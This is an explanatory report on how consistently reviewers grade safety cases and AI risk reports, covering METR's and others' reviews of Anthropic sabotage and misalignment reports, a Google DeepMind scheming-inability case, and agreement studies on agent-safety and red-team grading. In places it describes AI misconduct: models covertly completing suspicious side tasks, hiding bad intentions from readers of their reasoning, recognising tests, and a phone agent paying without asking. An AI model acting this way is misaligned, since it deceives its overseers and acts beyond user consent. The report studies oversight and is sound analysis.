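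Reviewers can also agree about the flaws in a safety case but grade it differently, partly because they disagree about how much a resolved defeater should count. Diemert and colleagues describe two views. On one, resolving a defeater only returns the argument to where it was before anyone raised the doubt. On the other, the developer deserves some extra credit for looking for problems and dealing with them. If a developer listed 14 defeaters and resolved 12, two reviewers who agreed about all 14 could therefore give the case different grades.

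Some engineers report the number of resolved doubts directly, as "12 out of 14", but this doesn't settle how confident anyone should be, because the two unresolved doubts might be trivial or fatal to the safety case. Practitioners also told Diemert and colleagues that an author can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater, which raises the count of resolved doubts without adding any evidence.

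### Putting numbers on confidence

Some researchers have tried to calculate the verdict with a formula. A reviewer assigns numbers to each piece of evidence, and the formula combines them at each step of the argument until it reaches the main claim. If this worked, reviewers who agreed about the evidence would always reach the same verdict, unlike the medical assessors who agreed on the score for every domain but gave different overall grades.

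Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such techniques. Most use either Bayesian networks, which combine probabilities, or a theory that splits opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For each technique, they looked for a case in which it gave an implausible answer, usually by making small changes to its inventors' own example. They found one for nine techniques. Two of the other three had no worked example to reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for the test.

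Ayoub and colleagues proposed a technique that gives the main safety claim three scores that add up to one. One of the counterexamples to it concerns a system with 21 hazards.

| Version of the argument | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence on every hazard | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Very poor evidence on one hazard | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| The same evidence, with 19 other hazards described as one | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |

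When the evidence on one hazard fails, the score barely changes, because the good evidence on the other hazards offsets it. But if an analyst describes 19 of those other hazards as a single hazard, the argument goes from acceptable to unacceptable, even though the system and the evidence are the same. Two reviewers could therefore agree about every piece of evidence and still reach opposite verdicts, only because one of them wrote a longer list of hazards.

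Another technique, by contrast, can hide disagreement. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence that the developer had identified all the hazards from 99.9% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Two reviewers with opposite views on whether the list of hazards was complete would therefore appear to agree closely about safety.

Graydon and Holloway argue that researchers should test whether different people who apply a technique to the same argument get similar results. If the results aren't similar, the technique isn't measuring confidence. Similar results wouldn't be enough to show that it is, because, as they point out, a technique that always returned medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable but useless.

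Cyra and Górski's experiment with 31 master's students came closest to such a test. The students used a five-point scale to rate how strongly each set of premises supported a conclusion, and later rated the same arguments again. Their second ratings typically differed from their first by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the type of argument. Inconsistency alone would therefore make two students with identical standards differ by about as much. The true figure could be higher, since some students may have remembered their first ratings and repeated them.

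Cyra and Górski's formula predicted the students' answers with a typical error of 0.66 to 1.10 points, so it was nearly as consistent with the students' answers as the students were with their own. The researchers had used the same answers to set up the formula, which makes the close match less impressive. The error also measures only how well the formula imitates students, who may have misjudged how strong the arguments were.

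Reviewers also have more opportunities to disagree when they use numbers. According to Diemert and colleagues, one recent technique needs four numbers for each piece of evidence and three for each claim above it, and an industrial safety case can have around 500 such elements. Each reviewer would have to choose at least 1,500 numbers. Few inventors of such techniques say how high the result must be to put a system into service, so reviewers who calculated the same result could still disagree about whether to do so.

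### What practitioners rely on

Few engineers use these techniques. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on safety cases or similar documents for real systems, in industries such as carmaking, aviation and defence. They averaged 16 years' experience in the field. Only two had used a numerical method on a real system, and 13 had a negative opinion of such methods.

All 19 had relied on review by colleagues or independent reviewers. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists, but only five described examining each inference in turn. Reviewing a safety case may therefore mean anything from checking the notation to examining the argument step by step. Some of the disagreement between two reviewers could come from using different review methods.

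Nine of the 19 interviewees raised subjectivity as a barrier, meaning that different people reach different results whether or not they use numbers. One imagined two colleagues choosing quite different inputs and asked, "who do we trust?" Another thought that engineers trust peer review too much. These are impressions from people the researchers knew or could reach through their professional networks, and nobody measured how often the interviewees' own reviews had differed.

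One interviewee said their organisation had written several safety cases for successive releases of a product before the team first looked deliberately for reasons to doubt its own argument. The team then found about 25 problems it had not seen before, about 12 of them hard to fix. It had presumably agreed that the earlier versions were sound.

Searching for defeaters makes agreement harder because the search has no natural end. Several interviewees said they didn't know when to stop. A reviewer with a week will probably list more doubts than one with a day, even if they think alike. The six people who reviewed the Gemini safety case had about a day a week for three months, and a second team with less time might have listed fewer objections.

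### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. Fuel had come into contact with a very hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

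The inquiry's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes the work of the three organisations responsible for the safety case, which took from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases and left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft. It deliberately did not tell its customer, a project team at the Ministry of Defence, how many hazards it had left this way. The project team failed to read BAE Systems' reports carefully and signed off the work. It then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and graded the fatal one "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, also signed off BAE Systems' work without having read any of the reports.

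The verdicts alone would show the three organisations in perfect agreement, but that agreement was very weak evidence, because at least one of them hadn't read the material and another had hidden its gaps. According to Haddon-Cave, those involved also widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

Haddon-Cave was writing after the accident, and hindsight may have made some of the mistakes look more obvious than they were. Audit firms make the same complaint about inspectors. But hindsight can't explain the unread reports or the number of open hazards, because anyone could have checked both before the accident.

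He later described the wider problem in two speeches. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he said that safety case auditors tend to check the process rather than the substance. Two auditors who check whether a hazard log exists and has the right signatures will nearly always agree, much as GRADE assessors did on questions they could look up. He also complained that safety cases give minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Counting shared flaws also gives minor and serious ones equal weight, so two reviewers could agree on 20 small flaws and both miss a serious one.

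In the other speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave warns about the "false comfort" of consensus. He prefers to have someone at the back of the room who asks awkward questions. He found that the culture at the Ministry of Defence rewarded people for conforming instead.

Lists of flaws that reviewers write before hearing each other's verdicts are much better evidence than a set of signatures. A list of specific flaws shows that its author has read the case, and QinetiQ would have had to open the reports to write one. Comparing two reviewers' lists can also show what each of them missed.

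## Do reviewers of the same AI risk report or safety case reach the same judgment?

Since October 2025, outside reviewers have published judgments on at least six AI safety documents, counting each separately reviewed section as a document. Whenever a reviewer graded the risk, the grade matched the developer's or came very close. Reviewers were much less willing to accept that the developer's evidence was strong enough to support the grade.

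### The documents and their reviewers

Five of the six documents are Anthropic's. The first is the 2025 pilot report on *sabotage risk*, the risk that a model pursuing its own misaligned goals contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. An internal team reviewed it, as did METR in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic wrote two more in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's argument that its models could not yet cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D).

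METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section in October, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. The sixth document is Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Document and reviewer | Developer's grade | Reviewer's grade | Does the evidence suffice? | Reviewer's access | Power to veto or redact the review |
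|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, 2025: internal team | very low risk, not negligible | agreed | doubts about some argument and evidence | same information as the authors | Anthropic could redact |
| Pilot report, 2025: METR | very low risk, not negligible | "low" in the summary, "very low" in the body | yes overall, with three significant issues | unredacted drafts, internal material, the internal team's draft review | Anthropic checked it before publication and changed nothing |
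| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, February 2026: METR | very low risk, not negligible | the same | several supporting claims weak | unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Anthropic could do both; METR reworded one issue |
| R&D section, February 2026: METR | very low risk | very low risk | no | survey questions, some monitoring results, an internal review | Anthropic could do both and did neither |
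| Misalignment section, August 2026: Jurkovic and colleagues | low risk | low risk, as a best guess | "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" | the internal version of the report only | Anthropic could do both and did neither |
| R&D section, August 2026: METR | low risk, warning threshold not crossed | low risk, threshold plausibly crossed | much of the key evidence open to several readings | private version of the report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had |
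| Gemini safety case: *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* | model unable to cause severe harm by scheming | no overall grade | only weak confirmation for deployment | published paper and brief contact | no veto reported; Google DeepMind could comment on a draft |

### The same grade for different reasons

METR and Anthropic differed most over the evidence in the February R&D section. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher. The model already scored near the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey. It asked 16 employees whether, with modest improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months.

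The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%. METR objected that the answers were therefore compatible with almost any risk up to 50%. It also thought the survey's title and wording might steer employees towards reassuring answers.

Five of the 16 employees first chose an answer above the lowest one. Three thought such a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five, and four changed their answers. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic still reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in its original review, but dropped the point from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

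METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate, but it agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence. A second reviewer who had only the report might therefore have given a different grade, even if they weighed the evidence in it the same way METR did.

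Anthropic also made its assessment earlier, in February, whereas METR finished its review in late April. METR's review of the sabotage report has the same complication, because METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without a major incident. Such evidence helps in judging a model that is already released, but it can't help anyone decide whether to release the next one.

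METR separately grades a report's reasoning, how adequately it presents its information, and how far METR agrees with each claim. The table counts the grades in METR's three fullest reviews. A serious flaw is one that creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion.

| METR review | Claims graded | Agree | Mostly agree | Uncertain | Claims with serious flaws in reasoning |
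|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 15 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| February R&D section, updated review | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

METR did not disagree outright with any of the 36 claims. It found serious flaws in the reasoning behind 13 of them, but still fully agreed with five of those, including the main conclusion of each report. In the R&D review, METR was uncertain whether Anthropic's argument was enough to show that the risk was *low*, yet agreed that the risk was *very low*. These grades are compatible because the first is for the argument and the second is for its conclusion.

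METR's rubric counts an issue as "critical" only if it is bad enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. If METR already accepts that conclusion for other reasons, it can't mark any issue critical, however weak the report's own evidence is. METR acknowledged that without outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have marked some issues critical if the answers had fallen short. Two assessors using the same rubric on the same report could therefore grade the same flaw differently if one knew more about the model.

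One finding about Opus 4.6 shows why risk and evidence need separate grades. Anthropic had reported that the model was much better than its predecessors at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, but later told METR privately that the experiment had problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected mistakes.

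Anthropic based its "low" grade for misalignment on its models' limited abilities, its safeguards and its alignment training. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the grade, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities. If the reviewers are right, the grade could become out of date as soon as models grow more capable, even if the safeguards and training stay just as good. Comparing only the grades would miss this disagreement, much as comparing verdicts on a safety case can miss that two engineers had different objections.

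Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose a reviewer would endorse a "low" grade 90% of the time when the risk really is low, and 60% of the time when it is higher. A reader who initially thought the two equally likely should be only 60% confident that the risk is low after reading the endorsement.

### One estimate on both sides of a threshold

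METR and Anthropic disagreed about a grade in the November review, although their estimates were very close. Both thought the catastrophic risk from models covered up to July 15 was low, but METR thought those models had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning. Models can cross that threshold while the risk is still low, since an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high.

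The disagreement was about how much AI was speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold in the policy Anthropic adopted in July. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI's own contribution plausibly explains the change, rather than, say, more computing power.

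Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

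A gap of 0.03 is much smaller than the uncertainty in such an estimate, so more data might not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. A rule for close cases could settle it, such as treating the threshold as crossed whenever Anthropic can't confidently rule that out. Auditors face the same difficulty when the error they estimate from a sample is close to the maximum they can tolerate.

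People at METR also disagreed. Most, but evidently not all, of the staff who worked on its wider assessment of AI research at Anthropic judged that the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, read the published version and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

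These judgments are not directly comparable. Anthropic's August report covers models up to mid-July, while METR assessed the pace of research in October. Cotra had not seen the redacted evidence. METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations who had seen it were significantly uncertain about what it meant.

### A stricter standard for Google DeepMind

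The reviewers of the Gemini safety case were harsher than METR, but they had chosen a different task. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as exploratory research, and they chose to apply the standard for a deployment decision. They also tried to show that the system was *not* safe to deploy, a technique meant to counter the tendency of people who write a safety case to look for support for their own view.

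Google DeepMind might accept most of the reviewers' findings and still consider the paper a success. A research paper may need to show only that the model did not robustly display the relevant abilities on the company's own tasks, and the reviewers found moderate confirmation of that. They gave a lower grade to the claim about deployment, for both situational awareness and stealth. Much of the apparent disagreement might have disappeared if Google DeepMind had stated which decision the safety case was meant to support.

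The reviewers had to supply other missing definitions. Google DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm", so they counted any single incident that caused losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They then disputed the claim that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause such harm, giving two counterexamples that involved no stealth. A faulty CrowdStrike software update crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024 and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software change.

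The reviewers' definition of severe harm sets a minimum of $1 billion, so it includes the CrowdStrike failure but not the Knight Capital loss, which was less than half that amount. But Google DeepMind had described severe harms in earlier work as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and it could reasonably reply that a day of computer crashes falls short of that. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every fact about CrowdStrike and still disagree about whether it refutes the claim.

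The team reported its judgment of the tests in words because the probabilities needed for a numerical score would have been "highly subjective". The two members who weighed the evidence found that the exercise helped their own understanding, but that its outputs were not directly useful. The team gave no overall confidence level for the safety case because it thought too many objections were unresolved for such a figure to mean much.

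All six reviewers first read the safety case separately and noted their own concerns. Comparing those notes could have made a small study of agreement, like the comparison of two engineers' lists of fallacies. The paper's main text instead combines the team's findings, which helps readers who want to know what is wrong with the safety case but doesn't show how many reviewers found each problem.

### What does "very low" mean?

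Reviewers can give the same grade and mean different things by it. In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. They had all approved the sentence, but their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

Readers often misinterpret probability words even when a report defines them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "unlikely" as a probability of at most 33% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%. When David Budescu and colleagues asked people to interpret sentences from its reports, many gave figures outside these ranges, usually closer to 50%. Printing the numbers next to the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

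In its pilot report, Anthropic explained the grade "very low but not negligible" by saying that its models did not pose a "significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe. Neither the grade nor the explanation gives a probability, so two readers could accept both even if one had in mind a chance of 1 in 100 and the other a chance of 1 in a million.

METR used the terms loosely as well. In the summary of its pilot review, it agreed with Anthropic that sabotage risk was "low", and in the body, that it was "very low". METR probably meant the same thing both times. But a year later, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treated the difference as news, reporting that Anthropic had raised its grade for misalignment risk from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August.

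Anthropic acknowledged in the August report that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the higher grade does not by itself show that the danger had clearly grown. Most of the limitations it lists concern what it might have missed. For example, its models might have stronger covert abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. If doubts like these led Anthropic to raise the grade, then its risk scale also reflects the quality of its evidence, and a reader can't tell from the grade alone whether the danger or the evidence has changed.

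Small differences in how people read words like "unlikely" can also add up over a long argument. Anthropic supports its claim that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely" with four weaker claims, each based on a different line of evidence. Two are that such misalignment is "unlikely", and two are that it is "somewhat unlikely".

One way to combine them is to start from even odds and treat the four lines of evidence as independent. A reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 20% and "somewhat unlikely" to mean 40% multiplies the corresponding odds:

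1/4 × 1/4 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 1/36

These odds correspond to a probability of about 2.7%. A second reader who takes the same words to mean 30% and 45% gets about 10.9%. The two readers differ by at most ten percentage points on any claim, but the second reader's final probability is four times as high as the first's. The lines of evidence probably overlap too, since they all concern models from one company, and a reader who allows for this would be less reassured than either of them.

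In March, METR had asked for something more testable. It noted that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how often or in what way a model would have to misbehave before the company concluded that the model had dangerous goals. A stated threshold would remove one source of disagreement, because two assessors could check the same observations against it, though it would not establish how likely a catastrophe is.

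### Why matching grades are weak evidence of reliability

METR and Anthropic gave the same risk level in four or five of the five reviews that METR published, depending on which part of METR's pilot review is taken as its grade. If the grade is the "very low" in the body of that review, they agreed on all five (three "very low" and two "low"), and kappa is 1. If the grade is taken from the summary, they agreed on four, and kappa falls to 0.62. Kappa is not worth much here because it depends so heavily on one loosely chosen word.

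Even a perfect agreement score would be weak evidence of independent agreement, because METR knew Anthropic's grade before giving its own. A reviewer who copied the developer's grade would also score 1. METR clearly did more than copy, but a reviewer who starts from "very low" and looks for reasons to reject it may reach a different answer from one who hasn't seen the developer's grade.

The parties also influenced each other's work. METR received the internal team's draft review of the pilot report while writing its own, and also saw a draft internal review of the Opus 4.6 report. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an Anthropic account of the pilot, describes the internal team as independent and says that the team checked the report's facts and reanalysed many of its results. The two reviews still can't be treated as separate measurements, though these checks may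 well have improved the report.

Anthropic also revised its reports in response to criticism. An earlier version of METR's pilot review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. METR (2026) published two versions of its Opus 4.6 review together. It removed two significant and six minor issues from the second version after Anthropic changed its report. In its updated R&D review, METR also graded changes that it expected Anthropic to make but had not yet seen.

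This back-and-forth can correct mistakes. During the pilot, Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on its model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions from anyone who reads that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report. The revision made the report more accurate, but it also removed a point on which two reviewers of the first draft might have disagreed. Bowman and colleagues thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the remaining disagreements.

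To measure agreement on documents like these, researchers would need reviewers' first drafts and the grades they gave before any discussion. METR usefully publishes both an original and an updated review, so readers can see what changed. But METR had already exchanged questions and answers with Anthropic before finishing the original versions.

Another problem is that reviewers have unequal access to evidence. METR had much more information for its November review than for its October review, which Jurkovic and colleagues called "relatively lightweight". The reviewers of the Gemini safety case had little beyond the published paper. In October, METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally careful reader of the public version would probably have graded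 the monitoring more generously.

Even with extra access, METR could not verify everything. For the pilot, it asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the model, then tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It managed to interview only one. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power the company had effectively used to train the new model. Another reviewer with the same access would have had to rely on the same unverified figures, so agreement between the two reviewers would not have made the figures more reliable.

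These cases also can't show whether some reviewers are more lenient than others. METR reviewed only Anthropic's documents, and the other team reviewed only Google DeepMind's safety case. Its harsher judgment may reflect a weaker safety case, stricter reviewers or both. To separate the two explanations, both teams would have to grade both companies' documents.

The stakes were also unusually low in at least one case. Anthropic (2025) stated that the pilot report was not "load-bearing" under its policy, since its model had not reached the level of ability that would require one. No release decision depended on the grade, and the company and its reviewers might have behaved differently if one had.

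### METR's independence

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that leading AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared this to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and too dependent on its goodwill to play that role.

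METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that such ties would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing the company. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its reviews, but it accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges considers worth millions of dollars. Some of its funding also came through a programme backed by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic, however, describes METR in its account of the pilot as having "no financial relationship" with the company.

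Gyges also points out that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. A reviewer who depends on access has a reason to avoid conclusions that would end it.

The reviews do not show whether these ties affected METR's grades. METR published severe criticism of Anthropic's evidence, including that one report did not adequately support its conclusion, but it endorsed the company's overall risk level every time. A reviewer reluctant to embarrass Anthropic might do that, but so might a neutral reviewer if the risk was low. Grades from reviewers without such ties, based on the same material, would help distinguish these explanations.

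METR has sought more access while narrowing what the company can suppress. For the pilot review, it let Anthropic check the text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement, on the informal understanding that Anthropic would look only for confidential information. In the reviews of the February reports, METR disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication and said it aimed to end that power. By November, Anthropic could only redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

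Anthropic announced the new terms on October 15. According to a Japanese news site (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*), six METR staff received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's published risk analysis. The terms address part of Gyges's earlier criticism, but working inside the company may strengthen the social ties that Gyges objects to.

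The reviewers of the Gemini safety case had no comparable working relationship with Google DeepMind, but they had their own incentive to find problems. One of their two stated aims was to investigate the value of external review, and a review that found nothing wrong would have done little to demonstrate that value.

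## How consistently are red-team findings, controls and company safety frameworks scored?

Researchers have measured agreement more carefully on small pieces of AI safety evidence than on whole risk reports. They usually ask two or more people to grade the same items without seeing each other's grades, whereas METR knew Anthropic's grade before giving its own. The items range from a single tap on a phone screen to a company's whole safety policy. Assessors have tended to agree well when a written rule settled most of the question, and poorly when they had to make up their own rules.

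### Single actions and responses

In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 moments at which an AI agent operating a phone could cross a safety line with its next action. For example, a user asks for a song, and the screen offers a paid subscription. The agent acts safely if it asks the user before paying, and unsafely if it taps the subscription button. If it taps somewhere irrelevant, the user loses no money, but the agent hasn't shown good judgment either, so Tang and colleagues put such actions in a third category, for failing to do anything useful.

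Two people with experience of mobile apps independently sorted 198 actions into these three categories, without knowing which model had produced each action or how the automatic scoring had classified it. They agreed on 86.1% of the 158 representative actions (kappa 0.78) and 85.0% of the 40 borderline ones (kappa 0.75). The borderline actions seem barely harder to classify, but they could be much harder, because the confidence interval for their kappa runs from 0.57 to 0.91.

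Both people worked from a written protocol that set out what the agent may do without asking. The choice of protocol can matter more than the choice of assessor. Tang and colleagues took 200 stored actions by the model Gemini 3.1 Pro and scored them again under a different protocol. The share scored as safe fell from 62.5% to 36.0%, and the share scored as unsafe rose from 7.5% to 34.0%. Two assessors who applied the two protocols perfectly, one each, would disagree on at least 53 of the 200 actions.

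Experts agreed much less in a study of AI responses to people with mental-health problems. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to grade the same 360 responses from four AI models to invented messages. The psychiatrists used eight five-point scales, including potential harm, empathy and "boundaries" (how clear the response was about the limits of AI). They received written descriptions of every grade and a 90-minute training session with practice grading.

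The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's grade ranged from 0.09 for boundaries to 0.30 for active listening. It was 0.27 for all scales combined, so nearly three quarters of the variation came from differences between psychiatrists or from chance. Averaging all three psychiatrists' grades raised reliability to 0.53. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a panel would need 11 psychiatrists to reach 0.80 overall and 42 to reach it on boundaries.

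The psychiatrists disagreed a lot on every topic, and most on some of the most dangerous ones. Jafari and colleagues found that grades typically lay 0.60 points from the panel's average for responses that might support suicidal thoughts or reinforce hallucinations, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant, but it was only 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

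### Different principles or careless mistakes?

The psychiatrists' grades for boundaries differed in a clear pattern, unlike the random mix of too-high and too-low grades that a careless assessor would give. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, while psychiatrist A mostly gave 3, 4 or 5. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A graded 4.

In interviews, C explained that a response earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few responses did. A thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Both rules are defensible, and each person's grades were consistent with their own rule.

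The psychiatrists also had different priorities. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. B cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help, since a safe but cold answer might drive them away. C looked for attention to the person's culture and circumstances. The average grades from A, B and C were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64.

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues describe as structured disagreement worse than chance. Alpha can be negative when one psychiatrist consistently grades higher than another, even if they don't rank the responses in opposite orders. Suppose one psychiatrist gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2. Their grades for the same response would always differ, whereas two grades drawn at random from all the responses would differ only half the time, so alpha would be about −1.

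Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion could resolve such disagreements, because one expert would have to abandon a clinical philosophy. That is probably too pessimistic about agreement on grades. A rubric rule on whether a response must include a disclaimer would probably have removed much of the disagreement over boundaries, because professionals can apply rules they would not have chosen, as auditors routinely do. But adding the rule would not show that it was right, and the psychiatrists' matching grades would hide their continuing disagreement about it.

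The evidence for principled disagreement is weaker on the other scales. The interviews took place after the grading, so the psychiatrists may have come up with reasons for grades they had given more casually. None of them graded the same response twice, so nobody knows how often their grades would have changed.

The paper is also inconsistent about how harmful psychiatrist C found the responses. C's average grades on the two harm scales were above 4.7, and Jafari and colleagues conclude that C saw the responses as more harmful as well as less helpful. But they also describe every scale as running from 1 for the worst to 5 for the best. If so, C saw almost no harm in the responses and little difference in harmfulness between them, which could explain some of the low reliability on those scales.

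Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start grading, and reporting grades separately for each approach. They also suggest treating strong disagreement as a reason for closer human review. Both ideas would suit safety evidence better than averaging, which would turn A's 4 and C's 2 into a 3, a grade that neither psychiatrist's rule would have produced.

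### How severe is a finding?

Red-teamers usually grade the severity of each weakness they find. The best evidence on how well people agree about severity comes from ordinary software security, where most organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, an assessor answers eight questions about a vulnerability, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network and how much data it exposes. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are "medium", scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and higher scores are "critical".

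The formula gives the same score to people who give the same answers, but one or two different answers can change the grade. Suppose an attacker can plant malicious code in a web page so that it runs in visitors' browsers. The attack is easy, needs no special access, exposes a little data and lets the attacker alter a little. The table shows how the score depends on the two questions still in dispute.

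| Must the victim do something? | Does the harm reach beyond the flawed component? | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 5.4 | medium |
| Yes | Yes | 6.1 | medium |
| No | No | 6.5 | medium |
| No | Yes | 7.2 | high |

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who used CVSS in their work. For one kind of vulnerability, 58% thought the victim must do something for the attack to succeed, and about 60% thought the harm stayed within the flawed component. Two randomly chosen participants would therefore agree on each question only slightly more than half the time. One participant compared answers to the second question to "coin tosses".

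Most of this disagreement seems to come from not knowing or misunderstanding the official guidance, rather than from principle. The guidance states that visiting the infected page counts as user interaction, but about 30% of participants had never read it. Those who answered more questions about the guidance correctly also scored vulnerabilities more accurately, while years of experience with CVSS made no difference. Part of the problem is that the guidance is spread over three documents and is sometimes hard to follow.

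Some participants also worked backwards from the grade they wanted. One admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily to force a low score for a weakness that seemed minor. A formula can't remove the influence of an assessor's overall impression if the assessor can see the result and adjust the answers.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants each scored two of the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of these participants changed at least one severity grade. Only 67 of the 118 repeated grades (57%) matched the originals. We can't expect people who change their own grades this often to agree closely with one another. Repeating some items would also have shown whether the psychiatrists were applying stable principles.

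Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose questions and vulnerabilities that experts had found troublesome, so assessors probably agree more in everyday use. They cite an earlier study by Holm and Afridi, in which people scored vulnerabilities, most of them chosen at random, under an older version of CVSS. The participants' severity grades differed from those in the main US vulnerability database 38% of the time.

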